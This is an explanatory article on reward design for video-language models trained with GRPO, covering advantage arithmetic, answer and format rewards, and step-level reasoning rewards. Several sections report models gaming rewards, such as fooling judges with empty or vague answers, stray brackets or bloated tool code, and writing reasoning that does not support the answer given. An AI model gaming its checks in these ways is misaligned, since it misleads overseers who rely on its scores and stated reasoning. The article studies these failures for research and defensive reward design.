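# Reward design for video-language models trained with GRPO: answer rewards, step-level reasoning rewards and reward hacking

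## How GRPO turns a score into training for a video-language model

A video-language model is a neural network that takes a text, such as a question, along with frames sampled from a video, and writes a text response. Since early 2025, many research groups have used reinforcement learning to train these models to reason before they answer. The model writes several responses to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for this. Reward design means deciding how to score the responses. Training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score, including behavior the designer didn't intend to reward.

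### What the model reads and writes

Most current video-language models have three parts, according to the survey *Video-LMM Post-Training* (Tang, Bi and colleagues, 2025). A vision encoder turns the video frames into vectors. A connector, usually a very small network, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then reasons about the question using the converted frames.

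*Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025), an early example of the whole method, includes a typical case. A multiple-choice question with four options asks which two turns will take a robot from a blue built-in bookshelf to the bathroom sink. The trained model wrote several paragraphs of reasoning between "think" tags, rechecked the options it had rejected, and put the letter C between "answer" tags. The tags let the scoring program find the letter, compare it with the correct one and assign a reward of 1 or 0.

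*ViSS-R1* (2025) describes the typical order of training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In the first stage, called the cold start, the model learns to imitate example reasoning traces. Feng and colleagues used 165,000 traces, written by a larger model and filtered by simple rules, for this stage and 260,000 questions for the second. According to Tang and colleagues, imitation comes first because it teaches the format and provides a stable starting point, without which reinforcement learning can go wrong early. Reinforcement learning follows because a model that only imitates cannot look for better ways of reasoning than those in its examples.

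*VideoRFT* (2025) compares a model trained only with reinforcement learning to one trained only with supervised learning. The reinforcement learning model scored 0.4 to 3.0 points higher on four of six benchmarks and 1.1 and 2.2 points lower on the other two, so neither stage clearly replaces the other on these benchmarks.

### From scores to advantages

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for text-only mathematics, modifying the older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to use less memory. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward for a response, and the trainer compares the actual reward with that prediction. The second network takes up a lot of memory, and it is hard to train because usually only the last token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives a reward. GRPO removes this network. The trainer instead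 samples a group of complete responses, or rollouts, to the same question and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage.

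Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54, which makes no difference to anything below.)

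If $p$ is the share of correct rollouts in the group, the two advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, as *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) derives. A rare success therefore earns a large advantage, and a rare failure a large penalty:

| Correct out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
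| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

It would be easy to conclude from the table that a group with one success moves the model most. It doesn't, because only one rollout carries the large number. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update from one question equals

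$$\sigma \, (\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct rollouts. The terms $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the correct and the wrong rollouts more likely. So the standard deviation, which sits in the denominator of every advantage, ends up as the multiplier on the whole update. An even split gives the largest multiplier, 0.5.

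Blind guessing on a question with four options would also get two out of eight correct, on average. The formula gives a correct answer +1.73 whether it was a lucky guess or was based on the frames.

### The objective, and one number for every token

The advantages enter an objective that training tries to increase. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$L_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big)$$

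The trainer averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, averages the results over the group, and subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{objective} = \text{mean}_i\big(\text{mean}_t\, L_{i,t}\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current model gives to token $t$, divided by the probability the model gave it when generating the rollout. The ratio is 1 at the start of an update and changes as training changes the model.

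The clip limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.50, raising the probability to 0.60 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. For a token in a wrong rollout with the same starting probability, the gain from lowering it stops at 0.40. The clip takes effect only when the trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts. The original *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update per batch, so the ratios of new to old token probabilities stayed at 1.

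The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference, usually the model after supervised training. The estimate for each token is $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04 and sampled 64 rollouts per question. PPO implementations usually subtracted the penalty from the reward, but GRPO subtracts it from the objective, so it doesn't affect the comparison between rollouts.

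The advantage $A_i$ has no token index because GRPO, in its usual form, computes one advantage per rollout and applies it to every token, in both the reasoning and the answer. If the model misreads a frame halfway through a rollout but still chooses the right option, training reinforces the misreading with an advantage of +1.73. When a careful rollout goes wrong only in its last line, all its tokens get −0.58, including those in the earlier reasoning.

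The bookshelf example has a sentence of this kind. The model justified its second turn by writing that the sink is "typically located on the left side of the bathroom", which is a guess about bathrooms in general, not an observation from the video. If this had been a training rollout with C as the correct letter, the answer reward would have strengthened that sentence as much as any other.

A reward like this is sparse because a single score, given at the end, covers hundreds of tokens. *DeepSeekMath* already included a step-level alternative, in which a process reward model scores each reasoning step and gives a reward at the end of that step. The trainer normalises these rewards over all steps in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that token onward. In a test on a small mathematics model, the step-level version did better than the answer-only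 version. However, it needs a reliable score for each step. Such scores are hard to produce for mathematics, and for video the scorer must also check each step against the frames.

### When every answer is wrong

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and standard deviation. The formula then divides zero by zero, so the advantage is formally undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. In practice, the advantage is treated as zero for every rollout, and the question affects the update only through the KL penalty. The same happens when all eight are right. Bay and Yearick call these tied groups "silent".

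Tied groups are common. If the model has probability $p$ of answering correctly, a group of $G$ rollouts ties with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a question the model gets right 5% of the time, the probability of a tie is 66% with eight rollouts and about 4% with sixty-four. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 text-only mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would tie. The share for a video dataset depends on how hard its questions are for the model being trained, but it is probably not negligible.

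If ties waste nearly half the computation, a designer will want a second reward to break them. The simplest candidate is a format reward, a small bonus for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required tags. If we add one with a weight of 0.1 to the all-wrong group and four of the eight rollouts comply, the rewards become four 0.1s and four 0s. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the rollouts with correct tags and −1 for the rest.

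Raising the weight to 1.0 makes the mean and the standard deviation both 0.5, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so when only one reward varies within a group, its weight has no effect.

The format weight matters in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. Suppose two rollouts are correct and have the right tags, two are wrong with the right tags, and four are wrong without them. At a format weight of 0.1, their advantages are +1.73, −0.43 and −0.65 respectively, so training still discourages wrong answers that have the right tags. At a weight of 1.0, the advantages are +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90, so training reinforces those wrong answers for their tags. A weight of 0.1 is therefore sensible for mixed groups like this one, but in all-wrong groups it acts at full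 strength. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the multiplier on the format-only update is 0.5, compared with 0.433 for a group with two correct answers.

Much of the later work on reward design responds to this arithmetic. One response is a gate, a rule that gives one reward only when another condition holds. If only correct answers can earn the format reward, every advantage in an all-wrong group stays at zero. The gate doesn't help with an all-correct group, though. If all eight answers are right and four of them earn the format reward, the other four get an advantage of −1, and training makes those four correct answers less likely.

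Another response is to change the algorithm. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give the format-only group advantages of ±0.05 at a weight of 0.1 and ±0.5 at a weight of 1.0, so the advantages scale with the weight. But it makes slower progress on hard questions. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled. DAPO, another variant, saves computation by discarding groups whose scores have a standard deviation of zero, but this doesn't help once a second reward makes the scores in a group differ.

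Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes more trouble when rewards take fractional values, as most scores for reasoning quality do. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training language models to recommend products, shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the standard deviation of a group that is not tied varies by a factor of only 1.51, so dividing by it is close to harmless. But when rewards are averages over 40 people's choices and every other rollout in the group scores zero, a rollout gets the same advantage whether it matches one person's choice or all 40. One training run with such rewards diverged after about 850 steps. A run on a different model, with a control on length, trained normally, so divergence is a worst case and not the typical outcome.

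In the extreme case of a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. If a judge (a separate model that scores responses) gives two wrong answers 0.70 and 0.71, GRPO turns the scores into advantages of −1 and +1, even if the gap is noise.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

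Designers can rarely compute the quality they want, so they score a substitute. For example, they use a matching answer letter as a substitute for understanding the video, and correct tags as a substitute for orderly reasoning. The substitute is called the proxy reward, and the quality it represents is called the true reward. Reward hacking usually means raising the proxy reward without improving the true reward, or while lowering it.

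Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a model's rule for choosing what to do, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

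A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, so the pair is unhackable even though the proxy leaves out the kitchen.

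Suppose one video question answering model ignores the frames, picks whichever option sounds most plausible and gets 62% right, while another uses the frames and gets 58% right. The first model gets a higher average answer reward, even though a designer who wants a model that watches the video would prefer the second.

Safe proxy rewards are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is demanding, because two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order are enough to make the proxy hackable, even if training would never lead from one to the other.

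Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the earlier definition of hacking too strict to be useful. They start from the model before optimisation, the base policy, and define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over that policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. For GRPO, the natural base policy is the model after its cold start. This threshold is clear, but it excludes a milder failure that would ordinarily count as hacking, in which a model's format score climbs while its understanding of video stays flat.

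The problem persists in frontier agents. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026, the tracker showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition gives the KL penalty a second purpose besides stability. A proxy that tracks the true reward near the base policy may stop tracking it farther away, so keeping the model close to the base policy limits the harm from optimising the proxy. They prove that optimising the proxy minus a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. Their results favour replacing KL divergence with a measure that compares the situations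 a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. A weaker correlation between proxy and true reward requires a stronger penalty, which leaves the model less room to improve.

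## Writing the answer reward and deciding whether to reward format

The answer reward compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. Multiple-choice letters, counts, time spans and sentences each need a different comparison, and every comparison misses some errors.

### Multiple choice and lucky guesses

The standard check for multiple-choice questions is exact match, the letter comparison from the bookshelf example. It almost never goes wrong, but it doesn't test how the model arrived at the letter.

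A random guess earns the full reward 25% of the time with four options and 20% with five. In a group of eight guesses, the probability that at least one is right is $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%, with four options and 83% with five. A model that ignored the video and guessed at random would therefore still produce a training signal on about 90% of four-option questions.

Lucky guesses mostly add noise, because they don't favour one way of reasoning over another and tend to average out over many questions. Elimination is worse, because it consistently rewards the model for studying the options instead of the frames. If the wording alone rules out two of four options, a guess between the other two earns the reward half the time.

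Designers disagree about the remedy. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two models that read images and video, rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank ones to remove the noise from guessing. *Video-ToC* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained only on multiple choice, because it tends to give a more accurate reward. *VideoKR* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept both kinds of question but deleted those that two models both answered correctly from the text and four random frames. Human annotators still marked 52 of 800 sampled questions as possibly answerable without the video, so some shortcuts remain. For video, filtering addresses the more serious problem, since rewriting a question removes the options but not the clues in its wording.

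### Numbers, moments and segments

Exact match also suits small counts, such as how many people enter a room. It is too strict for estimates: if the correct distance is 5 metres, 4.9 and 50 both earn nothing. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) gives partial credit with

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + (\hat{a} - a^*)^2}$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the model's number and $a^*$ the correct one. An error of 1 earns 0.5, an error of 2 earns 0.2 and an error of 10 earns about 0.01. The result depends on the units. Answering 2.5 metres when the truth is 2 earns 0.8, but the same answer in centimetres, 250 instead of 200, earns 0.0004.

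A reward based on relative error avoids this. *Youtu-VL* (2026) uses one for large counts and exact match for small ones. But relative tolerances fail on numbers that aren't quantities, such as years. A 5% tolerance would accept 1950 when the correct answer is 2020, which is presumably why the GLM team's chart checker treats years separately.

Partial credit can also create a training signal in groups with no correct answer. Suppose the true count is 12, four rollouts say 15 and four say 20. The *Video-FLAIR* formula gives them rewards of 0.1 and 0.015. As with a format bonus in an all-wrong group, these become advantages of +1 and −1, so training reinforces 15 as strongly as it would a correct answer in an evenly split group. The designer may want this, since 15 is closer to the true count.

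When the answer is a single moment in a video, *Video-FLAIR* lowers the reward linearly from 1 at the correct time to 0 at five seconds away, so an answer two seconds off earns 0.6. That window is strict for a two-hour film but very loose for a ten-second clip, where always answering with the midpoint would earn 0.5 on average if the correct moments were spread evenly.

When a question asks for the start and end of an event, the standard check is temporal intersection over union (IoU), which is the time the two segments share divided by the total time they cover. Suppose the event runs from 12 to 20 seconds and the model answers 15 to 25. The segments share 5 seconds and together cover 13, so the reward is 5/13, or 0.38. If the video were one minute long, answering with the whole video would earn 8/60, or 0.13.

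IoU is zero for every segment that misses the event, whether by one second or by an hour, so a model earns no more reward when its misses get closer. The same error also lowers the reward more on short events. Shifting an exact answer by one second lowers the reward by 3% on a 60-second event and by 67% on a two-second event.

*VideoAuto-R1* (2026) lets the model predict several segments and scores only the best match. On its own, this rule doesn't penalize extra guesses. In the example above, a model that listed every ten-second stretch of the minute would include the segment from 10 to 20 seconds and earn 0.8, twice as much as the single answer. A designer who scores the best match should therefore limit the number of segments.

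### Free text

Correct sentences rarely match the reference word for word, so Fu and colleagues, *VideoRFT* and *Video-FLAIR* score them with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is $2L/(m+n)$.

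If the reference is "the man puts the red cup on the shelf", the answer "the man takes the red cup off the shelf" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.78 because seven of its nine words match in order, although it reverses the event. "He shelves the red mug" is correct but scores 0.29. *Video-FLAIR* uses ROUGE-L as its reward because the benchmarks use it. This keeps training and testing consistent, but it means the test mis-scores answers in the same way as the reward.

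The alternative is to use a model as a judge. In *FrameMind* (2025), GPT-4o mini reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and grades how well the two answers match in meaning. Other systems try a fixed rule first and call a judge only when the rule finds no match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) shows why rules alone aren't enough, even for mathematics. Three rule-based checkers were over 99% precise, so almost every answer they accepted was correct, but on a hard dataset they recognised only 78% of the correct answers.

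A judge that reads only text can't compare the answer with the video. If the reference is "a dog" and the model writes "a dog, chased by a boy in a green coat", the judge can't check whether there was a boy. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which covers models that read images, describes a judge that also sees the image and rejects answers that add false claims. Doing the same for video would require running the judge on many frames for every rollout, which takes a lot of compute.

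### How models fool a judge

When a judge rejects a correct answer, training discourages that answer, but other correct wordings can still earn the reward. When it accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more common, which gives the judge more chances to accept it. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore proposes learning only from rejections when acceptances are unreliable.

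Two of the best-known examples are from 2025. In a pilot run for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, after more than 500 training iterations, the model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judges gave both responses high scores. In another run, the science and mathematics questions had a carefully tuned checker, but two groups of image questions did not. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and scores on science benchmarks fell sharply, so a weak checker for one kind of question can harm performance on others.

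Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge marked them correct even though it had the reference answer. They then tested a range of judges on five sets of text questions, using ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space and a colon. The last column of the table gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers with human labels.

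| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reliably predict whether it will reject empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B judged 94% of ordinary answers correctly but accepted two thirds of the empty ones. Leaving the question out of its prompt cut its acceptance rate for empty answers from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general questions. For video, the judge often needs the question to interpret a reference such as "the left one". Training a judge to reject empty answers worked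 better. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 responses down to their first sentence, labelled them as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The last row of the table shows the results for the judge trained on this mixture.

Newer judges have fewer of these weaknesses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges with 14 patterns of empty or manipulative answers on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and it never accepted any of the other patterns. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems.

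A loophole affects training only if the model produces responses that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues ran GRPO 36 times on a small text model, against seven judges, and could predict which loophole the model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. For example, a pattern that appears in 4% of 256 responses and passes 85% of the time earns about nine rewards per step. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest product, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them. Exploitation happened only on hard questions, where correct answers are rare, so a false pass earned about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy ones.

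However, Lyu and colleagues had planted examples of the 14 patterns in the fine-tuning data, because the original model produced any of them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A clean cold start probably gives some protection against these patterns, but the GLM pilot suggests that longer training can lead to others.

Three other papers from 2026 report models exploiting judges during training:

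- In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to fool a small judge with excess brackets and HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. A KL penalty prevented the worst of it, which is a reason for caution about recipes that leave the penalty out, as the GLM team's does.
- In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent put increasingly complex code into its tool calls until the judge passed them. Adding a check on style to the judge's criteria stopped this.
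- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that score medical answers against lists of criteria. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, performance on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge it kept improving.

*FrameMind* also used GPT-4o mini to judge video answers. Grading against a reference is easier than applying medical criteria, so the result may not carry over, but it is a good reason to check a sample of training answers with a stronger judge.

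### What the format reward is for

All these checks depend on finding the answer in the response. The GLM team tried having a language model extract it, found this inaccurate when answers were long or varied, and instead required the model being trained to mark its answer. A format reward gives the model credit for using such markers. It also keeps the reasoning separate from the answer, so a program can score each on its own.

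Fu and colleagues use a typical composite reward:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

The format part is 1 if the tags are correct and 0 otherwise. For multiple choice, a response in the right format earns 1.0 if the answer is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. *OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights for reasoning about images.

The format check is usually a regular expression, a text pattern that matches only the tags, so filler between the "think" tags passes as easily as careful reasoning. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025) adds a length bonus to the format reward, giving 0.5 for correct tags and up to 0.5 more as the reasoning gets longer. This encourages the model to write more, but the reward still doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

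### When a designer can drop it

Tan and colleagues tested whether the format reward has any effect after a cold start. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 reasoning traces, then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a format reward.

Tan and colleagues use what they call a reasoning-demand reward, which gives more for correct answers to questions that seem to need reasoning. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times without reasoning. If it gets $\alpha$ of the eight right, a correct answer during training receives a reward of $e^{-\alpha/8}$. They discarded very easy and very hard questions, which left values from 0.47 to 0.78. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel these values within each group, so they normalise first and then multiply the advantages by the value.

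| Training | MMVU | MVBench | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.2 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| GRPO without a cold start | 63.8 | 61.1 | 54.3 |
| Cold start only | 65.3 | 63.3 | 56.6 |
| Cold start, then GRPO with a plain answer reward | 65.6 | 64.2 | 57.6 |
| Cold start, then GRPO with the reasoning-demand reward | 66.1 | 65.0 | 58.6 |
| The same, plus a format reward | 66.2 | 64.7 | 58.6 |

The reasoning-demand reward added 0.5 to 1.0 points over a plain answer reward, a small gain reported without error margins. Adding the format reward changed the scores by +0.1, −0.3 and 0, and both models used the correct format in every test response. Tan and colleagues explain that the answer reward may already enforce the format, because a response without answer tags may earn nothing even if its answer is correct.

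This works only if the model already produces the tags fairly often. Suppose a model without a cold start uses them in 5% of rollouts and answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time. If the two are independent, only 1% of rollouts get any reward, and in 92% of groups of eight, all the rollouts score zero. With a format reward, a group would give a signal if it contained at least one tagged rollout, which happens in 34% of groups. A model like this needs the format reward, at least until it has learned the tags.

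No experiment here isolates the effect of the format reward without a cold start. Tan and colleagues trained a model without a cold start using only the reasoning-demand reward, and it still beat the base model on all three benchmarks, perhaps because the prompt spelled out the format. They don't report how often the model followed that format. Fu and colleagues kept their format reward when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B without a cold start. That model averaged 50.6 on knowledge-intensive benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for the version with one. To decide whether to reward format, it is sensible to sample a few hundred responses from the starting model and count how many the program can parse.

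According to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, mixing format and correctness rewards can destabilise training when format errors are frequent, so the model should learn the format during the cold start. The format reward is therefore riskiest for the models that need it most. If few responses parse, a short cold start may be the better choice where compute allows, and Tan and colleagues' took only 6.5 GPU hours.

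Before dropping the format reward, a designer should also check what the parser requires. If the parser reads only the answer tags, a model can stop writing its reasoning in "think" tags without losing any reward. A designer who wants to score the reasoning can have the parser reject any response without a complete "think" block, which makes the format a condition for the answer reward instead of a separate bonus.

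## What training on answers alone does to the reasoning

An answer reward leaves the reasoning unsupervised, and designers add step-level rewards to prevent four separate failures:

- The model misreads a frame but still picks the correct letter, so training reinforces the misreading.
- The reasoning argues for one option and the model answers with another.
- The model takes its answer from the wording of the question and options, and would have given the same answer without the video.
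- A mostly correct attempt earns nothing because one mistake changed the final answer.

A simple calculation shows how often mostly correct attempts could go unrewarded. Suppose a question takes five steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and any mistake leads to a wrong answer. Then 33% of rollouts are correct. Another 41% contain exactly one mistake, and they get the same reward of 0 as a rollout that is wrong from start to finish. Measuring how often GRPO causes misreadings, contradictions and text-only answers requires experiments, and their results partly conflict.

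### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEED-Bench-R1, a benchmark built from first-person videos of everyday activities. Each question gives the model a goal (such as cleaning the sink), a video of the progress so far and a frame showing the current view. The model chooses the next action from four options. The correct option is what the person did next, and the wrong ones are other actions from the same video.

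They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 of the benchmark's 50,269 kitchen questions and tested it at three levels. Level 1 has 2,432 questions set in kitchens from the training videos, and Level 2 has 923 set in new kitchens. Level 3 has 1,321 questions that also cover hobbies, recreation and work, set in new indoor and outdoor places.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
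| None | 38.4 | 40.1 | 31.3 | – |
| Supervised, on reasoning traces | 46.2 | 46.3 | 42.7 | – |
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

The last column is the percentage of responses in which GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning supported the answer, whether or not the answer was correct. Chen and colleagues compared 100 of these judgments with human ones and found a correlation of 0.82.

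One Level 3 question shows a golf driving range with a ball already on the tee. The GRPO-trained model reasoned that the next step was to move a ball to the tee, then correctly answered "hit ball with club". An answer reward gives this response full marks, although the reasoning gets the scene wrong and supports a different option. Attention maps showed that the model focused on the ball on the tee, even though its reasoning never placed it there. Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improved perception, and that the written reasoning did not improve as much.

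They attribute the low consistency to a reward that doesn't score the reasoning and a KL penalty that falls mostly on the reasoning, because it is much longer than the answer. The penalty keeps the reasoning close to the starting model's, while the answer is freer to change. The table supports the KL explanation, since removing the penalty raised consistency by 12.1 points. But they don't report how consistent the model was before training, so their experiment can't show that GRPO lowered consistency.

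### A bonus for reasoning that supports the answer

GRPO-CARE drops the KL penalty and adds a consistency bonus. If a piece of reasoning really supports an answer, a second model that reads the reasoning should find the answer likely. For each question, the trainer:

1. samples a group of rollouts and computes the answer and format rewards as usual;
2. keeps the rollouts whose answer reward is at least the group average, which for right-or-wrong rewards means the correct ones;
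3. gives a reference model the video, the question and the reasoning from each kept rollout, and averages the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the answer, with a cap of 0.95;
4. pays a bonus of 0.5 to each kept rollout whose probability is no more than 0.01 below the average of the kept rollouts.

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the reference model gives their answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. With the cap, the average is 0.69, so the two highest earn the bonus. If all eight have the right format, the advantages are +1.35 for the two with the bonus, +0.58 for the other correct ones and −0.96 for the wrong ones. Training still reinforces a correct answer with poor reasoning, but less strongly. If all eight are correct, only the bonus makes their rewards differ, and those without it get a negative advantage. If all eight are wrong, none can earn the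 bonus, not even a mostly correct attempt.

The reference model starts as a copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, the trainer mixes 0.5% of the current model's weights into the reference, a method called an exponential moving average. The reference changes so slowly that the starting weights still make up 61% of it after 1,000 steps.

With a reference that never changed, the Level 1 score was 51.6, and with the current model as its own reference it was 52.7. Both are below the 55.4 that GRPO reached with no KL penalty and no bonus, so a badly chosen reference was worse than no bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that a frozen reference can't keep up as the reasoning improves during training, while a model that scores itself tends to confirm its own mistakes. The score was also sensitive to other settings, and mixing in 0.1% at each update instead of 0.5% lowered it from 57.0 to 52.5.

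The full method, GRPO-CARE, scored 6.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on Level 3 and 24.5 points higher in consistency. Removing the KL penalty accounts for 4.6 and 12.1 of those points, so the bonus added 2.1 points of accuracy and 12.4 of consistency. The full method's Level 3 gain was larger on two other models, at 8.9 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 8.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. GRPO-CARE also did better on text, scoring 81.6 on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 74.1 for GRPO.

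Higher consistency does not guarantee higher accuracy. In one variant, the reference model wrote its own answer after reading the reasoning, and the rollout earned the bonus if that answer was correct. Consistency rose to 86.4%, but the Level 3 score fell to 49.4, below the score without any bonus. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to randomness in the sampled answers.

The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true. Reasoning that misdescribes the video and then names the correct option would make that option very likely, and would probably earn the bonus. In the golf example, the GRPO-CARE model correctly described the ball as being on the tee, but then wrote only that "the answer is straightforward", without explaining why hitting the ball comes next.

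### How consistency changes from stage to stage

Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R2*, supply the missing comparison, because they measured the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training and after each stage. Their first measure, Think-Answer Consistency (TAC), is the share of correct responses in which the reasoning reaches the same answer as the one the model finally gives:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{\text{correct responses whose reasoning reaches the final answer}}{\text{all correct responses}}$$

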